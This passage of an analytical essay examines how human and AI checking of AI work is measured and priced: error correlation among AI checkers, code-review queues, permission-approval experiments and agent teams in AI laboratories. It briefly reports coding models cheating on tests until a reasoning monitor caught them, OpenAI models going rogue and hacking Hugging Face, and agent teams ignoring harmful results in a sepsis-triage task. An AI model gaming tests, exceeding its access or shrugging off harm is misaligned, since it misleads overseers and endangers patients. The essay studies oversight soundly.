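This is bad for the experts, but it also reduces the need for them. A record of rejected drafts can teach software what to reject, and the same paper advises companies to collect such records because they make checking cheaper. So the loss of junior jobs makes checkers scarcer, while the experts' corrections reduce the need for checkers. Whether checking remains a bottleneck depends largely on which effect is larger. The core model can't be used to compare them, because it leaves out how experts' corrections affect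 the cost of automation.

### A finding or a definition?

The claim that people will always supply the non-measurable part, N, follows from how the model defines N. When a check becomes measurable, for example because software can run a test on a program, Catalini, Hui and Wu reclassify it as execution and move it from N to M, where agents can do it. Whatever remains in N is therefore human by definition, no matter how many kinds of checks machines can do.

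How much checking is left for humans is an empirical question. The human part should matter less as checks move from N to M, but its exponent stays the same. If the exponent fell from 0.5 to 0.1 as machines took over more of the checking, a hundredfold rise in verified agent labour would raise effective labour 63 times instead of ten. Evidence that new work needing human checks appears at least as fast as software takes over old checks would establish a lasting human limit, but the paper doesn't measure either rate.

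MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". But biology doesn't fix how much a person can check in an hour, and the paper itself recommends tools that summarise what agents did so that experts can check more of it.

The model also relies on people for research. New knowledge comes only from human time, both steering and routine, multiplied by existing knowledge. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect agents to generate hypotheses and design experiments, as they write in their introduction, but agents don't appear in that equation. The 3 per cent growth rate above takes progress in technology as given. If agents also did research, growth could be faster even if people still did all the checking.

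Catalini, Hui and Wu criticise Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb for treating human judgement as fixed. They argue that agents will learn to notice opportunities and choose the best action by exploring combinations of ideas and simulating the results. They expect this to shrink the "flexibility gap" between human and machine judgement. They think the ability to hold agents to a standard will stay scarce. A manager may recognise good work on sight but be unable to write a test for it, and may be able to judge the work of one agent but not of a hundred at once.

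Catalini, Hui and Wu are right that a model shouldn't assume machines will never judge well, but for the same reason it shouldn't assume machines will never check well. An agent that can work out the best action in a new situation can often also tell whether another agent chose it. The manager with a hundred agents is a good example of limited human attention, but it doesn't show why the manager has to be human.

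Catalini seems to accept much of this. In an interview in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini called appeals to taste or judgement as protection from AI "mostly cope", and expected machines to match human intuition about the unknown in less than ten years. Catalini named three kinds of work that escape measurement: frontier research, politics and other work that depends on agreement between people, and deciding what is worth caring about. The last two depend largely on people's preferences, so they may give people a lasting role without much work, as in the hospital example.

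### When AI checks AI

Catalini, Hui and Wu also let AI do the checking. The cost to verify is then the cost of a human check or of the computing for an automatic one, whichever is lower. As compute gets cheaper, automatic checks come to cost less than human ones, and the measurability gap appears to close. But the authors expect the AI doing the work and the AI checking it to share blind spots, which would make firms confident in work that is still faulty. They represent this by multiplying the rate at which alignment decays by a penalty, κ, which they assume is much larger than 1.

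The result depends on the size of κ and on how much of the gap AI really closes. In the model, alignment settles at

alignment = human oversight time ÷ (human oversight time + κ × drift × gap)

Alignment is 71 per cent when oversight time and drift are both 0.5, the gap is 0.4 and there is no AI checking (κ = 1). If AI checking leaves the true gap unchanged and κ is 10, alignment falls to 20 per cent. If AI checking cuts the true gap to 0.04, alignment stays at 71 per cent with κ at 10 and rises to 93 per cent with κ at 2. The paper gives no estimate of κ.

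There is good evidence that AI systems share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Suppose one model checks another by answering each question itself and approving any answer that matches its own. If the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the first model got wrong, it would approve 30 per cent of the first model's mistakes, compared with 17 per cent if its wrong answers were random.

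Shared errors also weaken a second check. If each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of errors, and work passes only if both approve it, then

share of errors that pass both = 0.1 × 0.1 + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9

If the two checkers miss errors independently, 10 in every 1,000 errors get through. If their misses have a correlation of 0.9, 91 get through, only slightly fewer than the 100 that get past a single checker.

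Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between models' errors by having models choose the better of two answers and comparing their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of a leading model and a smaller open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07, though the smaller models were right just 66 per cent of the time.

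The table applies these figures to errors that get past two checkers. It is only a rough guide, because choosing between two answers is a different task from finding mistakes in finished work.

| Second checker | Errors it misses alone | Correlation with the first | Errors that pass both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 |
| Independent | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Another leading model | 10% | 0.56 | 60 |
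| Almost a copy of the first | 10% | 0.9 | 91 |
| Smaller open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 44 |

A weak second checker can therefore catch more of the remaining errors than a strong one if its mistakes differ from the first checker's. But it would also reject a lot of good work, which a person or another system would then have to review. Catalini, Hui and Wu advise companies to use different families of models for checking. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same one, which suggests that buying from several leading companies isn't enough.

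Changing the type of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two made many of the same errors. Some of these may be cases where human graders followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves. Better instructions might fix the errors caused by unwritten conventions, but a more independent checker wouldn't resolve disagreements among the graders.

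These are reasons to distrust agreement between AI checkers, but they don't show that people must do the checking. Where human checking is too expensive, the alternative to an AI checker is often no check at all. A checker that misses 10 per cent of errors cuts the number that get through by 90 per cent. False confidence would outweigh this gain only if it led the firm to produce more than ten times as much work, or if the missed errors were much more harmful than the rest. The paper's conclusion describes coding models that learned to cheat on tests and were caught only because a second model was monitoring their reasoning. It also allows that people may "inevitably" rely on AI to verify AI in the future.

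People may still be needed to find the errors that all the AI checkers share. Software can catch some errors without knowing the right answer, because a model that asserts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this fails when models share an error and are consistent about it. Somebody then needs trusted answers from another source. Hossain and colleagues based their main estimate of shared errors on 1,133 examples, and used 100 human-labelled ones for each new application to choose how to combine the AI checkers' votes. If samples of that size are still enough as output grows, the human time doesn't have to grow with it, though people would need to draw a new sample whenever the work or the models changed.

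## Software development: what checking AI's code costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu treat human checking as the scarce input but don't measure it. Software development is a good place to find measurements, because programmers took up AI agents early and their tools record who approved what. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public API. The quantities that matter for the economic models are how much time people spend checking and how many errors they catch.

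### METR's trials

The evaluation group METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

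Judging by screen recordings, checking accounts for only part of the slowdown. Programmers who could use AI spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, and without them the task would still have taken about 108. Programmers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, much of it for suggestions they then rejected. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions.

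That result is now out of date. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but call them an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. METR estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 per cent for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4 per cent for the 47 new recruits. Both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to join a study that made them do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

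Self-reported gains are much larger. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR suspects that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard for their data. It also doubts that the gains are as large as reported, because programmers in the first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

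METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), describes a pilot in which everyone had AI but the model varied. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The better model therefore saved 45 per cent of the human time, including any time spent directing and checking the AI. But checking was unusually easy in this task, because anyone can run the program and time it.

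### More code, longer reviews

In most firms a second person reviews code before it goes into the product, so faster programming doesn't necessarily mean more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding productivity rose with both AI assistants and agents, but the gains didn't fully translate into software output. For agents, they trace the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which programmers wrote much more code with AI, but their releases of new software didn't increase as much.

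Longer reviews are a sign that people in these firms were still checking the code. If they had approved it without checking, review would not have become a bottleneck, but the finished product would have had more faults. A short review queue may therefore mean either that checking has become efficient or that it has almost stopped.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how AI can lengthen a queue even when it reduces the average work per change. Suppose a team takes one hour to make each change by hand. With AI it spends 12 minutes on review, but one change in 20 contains a fault that the review misses and that later takes ten hours to repair. The average human time per change, including repairs, falls from 60 minutes to 42. The wait, however, depends on the squares of the times as well as their average. If the team supplies one hour of attention per hour, and λ changes arrive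 per hour at random moments, then

average wait = λ × average squared time ÷ [2 × (1 − λ × average time)]

The average squared time is 1 by hand and 5.24 with AI, because the occasional ten-hour repair holds up everything behind it.

| Changes arriving per hour | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 0.95 | 9.5 hours | 7.4 hours |
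| 1.1 | grows without limit | 12.5 hours |
| 1.5 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

In this example, AI shortens the wait only if the team would be close to overloaded without it. If AI leads programmers to submit more changes, say 1.5 an hour instead of 0.9, the team never catches up.

Bartolucci and Vivo also derive that a reviewer with a long queue should let more changes through unread and spend less time on each of the rest, because time spent on one change delays all the others. Changes therefore get less checking on average when more code is arriving.

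### What people approve and what they stop

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked the user's permission before each action. Users can also let it approve everything automatically and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them, and people with around 750 sessions in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

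Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. The rise in interruptions supports this, and about a third of interruptions supply missing technical context or corrections, which takes some attention. But users still leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted, and the logs don't show whether anybody was watching.

A later experiment tested whether people notice danger when the agent does ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. So Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in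 a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated check, itself an AI system, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers caught six of those. Adding a human approver after the automated check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

This result is open to doubt because the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and because Anthropic was announcing automatic approval as the new default, which lets its agents run for longer. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in live use. Even so, six out of seven people approved clearly dangerous commands.

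People pay more attention to plans. When Claude Code presents one for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and estimates that people make roughly 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The figures are approximate because a language model did the classifying. They suggest that people still largely set the direction but have stopped doing much of the step-by-step checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite a weakness in this arrangement, which is that experienced programmers tend to assume an agent will do what its plan describes, and reviewing the plan won't help if the agent does something else.

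### Delegating too much

Fatigue may explain some of this, but checking can also decline because the worker gains too little from it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses what share of her tasks to give to AI and how hard to check the results. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Her gain is proportional to the share she delegates, so she delegates either everything or nothing, and a small change in her circumstances can make her switch from one to the other.

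In their numerical example, a worker gets 75 per cent of tasks right and the AI gets 65 per cent. When a task goes wrong, the worker loses 14 units and her employer loses 26. A slow worker spends 2.5 units of effort on a task. Doing it herself raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth only 1.4 units to her, so she prefers to delegate. Those ten points are worth 2.6 units to the employer, which loses only 0.75 from her effort, so it prefers that she do the work. The table shows the model's results for this worker and for a faster one who spends 1.2 units per task.

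| Worker | What she does once AI is available | AI errors she catches | Tasks done right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, poor at checking | Delegates everything, checks nothing | 0% | 65% |
| Fast, fair at checking | Delegates everything, checks a little | 25% | 72% |
| Slow, good at checking | Delegates everything, checks carefully | 58% | 80% |

The fast worker is at the point where delegation only just becomes worthwhile to her. If she were any worse at checking, she would do every task by hand and get 75 per cent right. A slight improvement in her checking leads her to delegate, and the quality of her work falls. Training people to check better could therefore lower the quality of some people's work, though a large enough improvement helps everyone in this example.

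### The price of vigilance

The other explanation concerns pay. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call it the human-AI contracting paradox, which Knowledge at Wharton, their school's magazine, summarises: the more reliable the AI, the more it costs to motivate people to check it. Let c be the effort that a careful check costs the reviewer, and p the chance that the AI has made an error. If the reviewer earns a reward only for catching errors, checking is worthwhile when

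reward ≥ c ÷ p

If a check costs £5 of effort, the reward for catching an error must be at least £50 when the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and £500 when it is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

The employer pays the larger reward a tenth as often, so the expected cost is £5 per item in both cases. Total pay rises only if the employer can't see how hard the reviewer works, pays for correct output instead of for caught errors, and can't fine the reviewer for mistakes. Yin, Su and Li (2026) analyse this case in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of their own. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99 per cent of the time and collects nearly all the pay. Checking raises accuracy to 100 per cent at best, so the employer has to pay £500 for every correct item to make the extra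 1 per cent worth £5 of effort. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate pay rules don't solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy, although the cost may rise more slowly.

Their solution is to plant errors. If the employer puts a known mistake into 5 per cent of items and pays £100 for each one the reviewer corrects, the reviewer earns an average of £5 per check, however rarely the AI makes mistakes itself. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted mistakes from real ones.

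The paradox matters less for cheap mistakes. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a £5 check is worth making only if an error costs more than £500. An employer whose errors cost £100 should probably stop paying for checks, so it doesn't matter if reviewers stop looking. The problem is with rare, expensive errors, such as a deleted customer database. Knowledge at Wharton reports that firms facing such errors may delay adopting advanced AI, accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. Neither model includes other reasons most reviewers have to check, such as professional pride and having to repair the damage themselves.

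### Reviewers employed and errors caught

Many of the economic models measure oversight by the labour that goes into it. By that measure, the testers in Anthropic's experiment supplied as much oversight per hour after 50 requests as at the start, although the share of dangerous commands they caught had fallen by about 70 per cent.

The difference is large enough to change the results. In the three-step chain used earlier to illustrate Demirer and colleagues' model, the AI gets 27 per cent of jobs wrong, and the person at the end is supposed to catch every failure. If that person missed errors as often as the testers missed dangerous commands, 24 per cent of the accepted output would still be bad. The firm would pay to check every job and get almost no benefit. Ordinary coding errors may be easier or harder to spot than dangerous commands, so this is only an illustration.

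An economist who measures oversight by counting reviewers could therefore overestimate what is lost when software replaces them. Where reviewers approve code out of habit, the firm loses very little checking and saves their salaries. This may not be true everywhere, because review at the 718 firms took enough real effort to limit output. Errors caught per hour would be a better measure of the oversight input, and firms could estimate it by planting errors, whether or not they tie pay to the results.

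### Cheaper checks

Tests reduce the time people spend checking code. A programmer writes a test once, and software then runs it on every later change at almost no cost. But a test catches only the kinds of fault its author thought of. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers often assume code is correct if it passes its tests. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that AI agents working alone on some of the projects in their trial could often get the main function right but typically left out documentation or tests that the projects required.

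There is some evidence that people now spend less effort correcting AI's code. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. Better models could explain this, but so could new users with different work, since the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis doubled. The figures for Anthropic's own staff are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If staff had merely stopped paying attention, we wouldn't expect the success rate to improve so much.

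In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. He also values knowing which tasks AI does reliably, because it lets people save their checks for the others. Under the vigilance formula, for example, when errors become ten times rarer, the reward for catching one has to rise from £50 to £500. But if a tool also cuts the effort of a check from £5 to 50p, the reward stays at £50, and the expected cost of checking each item falls to 50p.

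## AI research laboratories: agents that direct and check other agents

Programmers now leave much of the step-by-step work to agents, but people still set the goals and do most of the final review. In the laboratories that build AI, agents have started to do some of the oversight too, by watching training runs, managing teams of other agents and reviewing the results. Growth models of automated research depend on agents doing this successfully, because AI that supplies all the research also has to choose the topics and find the mistakes.

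### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers the work that its own researchers hand to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23 per cent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the complex code that serves finished models to users.

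The researchers chose the tasks, and people learn what an agent is good at. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so better delegation could explain part of the improvement. Suppose agents succeed at 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones throughout the period. If the share of easy tasks rises from 26 to 72 per cent, the overall success rate doubles from 23 to 46 per cent although the agents are no better. The example is extreme, and the models did improve between March and October, but the figures don't separate the effect of better models from that of better delegation.

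In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI system also judged whether each task had succeeded. The report calls this system an agentic classifier, and it leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures follow the same method, both choices affect the reported success rate. If 30 tasks in 100 were uncertain, a success rate of 46 per cent among the other 70 would be compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 32 to 62 per cent. If the classifier wrongly passed a tenth of the failures, a measured rate of 46 per cent would correspond to a true rate of 40 per cent.

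Anthropic's measure has a similar weakness. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, so the 26 per cent includes human oversight by definition.

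Only some of this work is oversight. OpenAI's September report sorts agents' work using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. The last column below roughly matches these phases to the parts of oversight.

| Phase | What it includes | Part of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Direction |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Partly direction |
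| Build | Code and datasets | None |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models | Checking, when it means watching for faults |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment | Mostly checking |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Partly direction |

The 79 per cent figure therefore covers checking, the 25 per cent figure covers execution, and the 46 per cent figure combines everything that researchers delegated. These figures don't show that agents oversee better than they build. A training run produces a constant stream of measurements, and a crash or a sudden jump in the error rate is easy to recognise, so monitoring a run is what Acemoglu would call a task with a measurable outcome. Judging whether an experiment answers its intended question is also checking, but it is much harder to score.

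High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This is weak evidence about who directs the work, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People also had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

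### Choosing what to try

A researcher often has two plausible next steps and time for only one. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models choose between such steps, an ability they call taste. They collected records of agents working on software and machine-learning problems and looked for forks, which are points where the work could go in two directions and the record later showed which was better. Some forks came from two attempts at the same task that diverged, and others from a single attempt in which the agent went the wrong way, noticed and recovered. They gave each model the record up to the fork and had it choose a direction.

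The test has 502 such questions. Because many models tend to choose the first option, Pan and colleagues asked each question twice with the options reversed, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25 per cent. The best of 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent. A model that reliably answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly and guessed the rest would get about the same score, and would score about 73 per cent if each question were asked only once.

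Accuracy depended on how far ahead the model had to predict. When the record already contained a fact that ruled out one direction, the average score was 62.3 per cent. When only substantial later work would settle the matter, it was 21.0 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Scores can fall below that level because a model that always picks the first option gets zero. Extra reasoning didn't help. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed one model's score by −0.2 points and another's by +2.2, although both models already reasoned longest about the forks they most often got wrong.

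Pan and colleagues discarded about nine-tenths of the candidate forks, including those that every one of their AI judges could answer from the wording alone. The remaining questions are therefore harder than average, and the scores don't show how often AI gets everyday research decisions right. Interpreting the scores also requires knowing how well people would do on the same questions. Human reviewers agreed with the answer key in 98.8 per cent of their clear judgements, but only after they had seen how each direction turned out. Their agreement is good evidence that the key is right, but it doesn't show that people would have chosen correctly in advance. A human director would also have to guess if the deciding facts didn't yet exist at the fork.

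When nobody can tell in advance which of two research directions is right, a laboratory can sometimes try both. Suppose the right direction is worth £1,000, the wrong one is worth nothing, and following either to the end costs £200 of computing. An AI that guesses earns £300 on average. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time and charges £40 for the decision raises that to £560, but an AI that tries both earns £600. If each trial costs £400, trying both earns only £200, while following the person's choice earns £360 on average. So human judgement is worth most when trials are expensive, as with a large training run, and very little when they are cheap. In Farach's model, the time such decisions take limits a manager's span of control. Farach cites the results of Pan and colleagues but warns that they don't measure that limit. To measure it, researchers would first have to classify decisions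 by how costly or irreversible they are.

Taste can also improve with training. Pan and colleagues trained a model on explanations of the right direction from a teacher model that already knew it. The trained model then chose better on new tasks and completed more of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

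Some research choices have no known right answer to check against. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models the goal and results of a machine-learning paper and asked which of two follow-up projects to pursue. They used 80 such pairs from 19 papers and compared the models' choices with the directions proposed by the papers' human authors, without assuming that those authors were right. Models sometimes disagreed with the authors consistently, and different models shared some of these preferences. The shared preferences could reflect good taste or a common bias. Either way, if every laboratory let AI choose its topics, they might all neglect the same ones. People with different tastes could then be useful even if none of them chose better than the AI on average.

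OpenAI's researchers are divided about how long they will keep this part of the job. In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI, they criticised the agents' research judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about how to train the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

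### AI as project manager

Directing a project also means dividing it up, assigning the parts and changing the plan when something goes wrong. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) built a simulator to test whether AI can do this. Their manager agent receives a goal such as "write an updated quarterly report for the client" and breaks it into tasks that depend on one another. It assigns each task to a person or an AI worker, inspects the results and stops the work if something fails. It has to follow rules and meet deadlines, and it may not be able to observe directly how much the client cares about speed, cost or quality.

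Managers based on GPT-5 could finish the work, obey the constraints or be quick, but over 20 workflows they couldn't reliably do all three together. This result is from October 2025, so it is weak evidence about the best current models. Economists can learn more from the study's design, in which a human client chooses the goal and the priorities, and the agent handles everything between the goal and the finished report. Companies pay managers for much of that work, so AI could take over most of the time spent directing work while people kept the part that depends on their preferences.

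### What AI reviewers catch

There is less evidence on checking. Anthropic's automated check, described above, blocked 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, but recognising a dangerous command is easier than finding a subtle error in an experiment. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Without that figure, it's hard to tell whether AI reviewers are better or worse than the people they would replace.

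We can calculate how good a reviewer would have to be. If the reviewer accepted all good work but missed one in ten failures, 11 per cent of the accepted two-to-four-hour tasks would be bad at October's success rate. For code that serves models, where the success rate is 25 per cent, the figure would be 23 per cent. If the reviewer missed only one failure in a hundred, those figures would fall to about 1 and 3 per cent.

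On 6 October OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. When agents build on each other's results, an early check is more useful than a late one because it also protects the work that follows.

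People also rely on AI to check AI when there is too much material for them to read. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined the incident. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that they used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's own AI. At $100 an hour, the same money would pay for about two years of one person's work. The investigators warned that depending on OpenAI's models could weaken their findings, presumably because those models might share blind spots with the ones under investigation.

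People mostly seem to step in at the start or end of a task. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The agent had already done what would ordinarily count as checking, and the engineer could repeat the tests or accept their results.

### Whose job is safety?

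Even agents that can check well may not do so in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

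The instructions set two goals that no software could achieve together. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required catching at least 27 of them. That costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, while an average budget of $1,000 per patient covers treatment for only 14 of them. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

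Teams fell much further behind single agents when they ran on the most capable models. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, or 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points with two weaker models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, so better models don't always make worse teams. But a company can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent.

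Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, because each had its own module to work on. Agents that did see a harmful result were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's problem. Users usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but in a team this meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole system.

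They then tried several remedies. A group chat helped a little with two of the models. Assigning each programmer a reviewer didn't close the gap, nor did having programmers review each other or having the manager review everyone. Reviews that explicitly asked about the safety of the whole system also failed on the sepsis task, as did making every programmer personally responsible for safety and requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

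The most effective remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with the authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these changes brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. The safety lead alone was the next most reliable remedy, though its effect was uneven on two models. Knowing the goal and having the power to act on it seem to matter more than the number of agents checking. In the two-task example, doubling the number of AI reviewers might therefore add almost nothing to oversight, while reorganising the same agents could improve it a great deal.

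The single agent is a debatable standard. A hospital with a fixed budget might prefer the team's cheaper software, and Srinivasan and colleagues count that as a failure because they take the single agent's choice as the target. But the team weighed lives and costs differently because of how the manager divided the work, not because anyone decided it should, and a hospital that bought the software wouldn't have known. Human teams also suffer from diffusion of responsibility, so a fair test of AI oversight would compare the AI teams with teams of nine people rather than with one ideal engineer. Naming a safety lead doesn't settle accountability either, since an agent can't pay compensation to a patient's family.

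### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues provide a way to assess whether checking keeps up as AI takes over more research. They define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs (demand) and how much it gets. They distinguish the oversight achieved from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, time and tools available for checking. A laboratory with plenty of capacity can still have a gap if it decides checking is too slow or expensive.

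AI research can narrow the gap in several ways. Agents free researchers from routine work, and they leave detailed logs that are easier to audit than a person's work. Companies can monitor agents continuously, which few employees would accept. AI tools may also make each hour of human review more productive, or replace it, and agents may make fewer mistakes than people.

Other effects also make human oversight harder. Agents produce more experiments and code, and the results may be harder for people to understand. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and companies may employ fewer of them. If AI progress gets faster, each decision has larger consequences and people have less time to make it. There are already signs of faster progress. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined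 tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably in large part because of help from AI.

The table shows how some of these changes affect an imaginary laboratory. The laboratory starts with 100 experiments a month, each needing an hour of review. Every figure is in hours of unaided human review, and each row adds one change to the row above.

| Change | Needed | Achieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
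| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Agents run ten times as many experiments | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| Researchers spend freed time on review | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| AI tools make each hour of review cover four times as much | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Agents make half as many mistakes, which halves the review needed | 500 | 800 | None |
| The laboratory halves its reviewing staff | 500 | 400 | 100 |

The gap closes without any increase in staff, then reopens because of a decision about costs. So even a good forecast of what AI can do wouldn't be enough to predict the gap.

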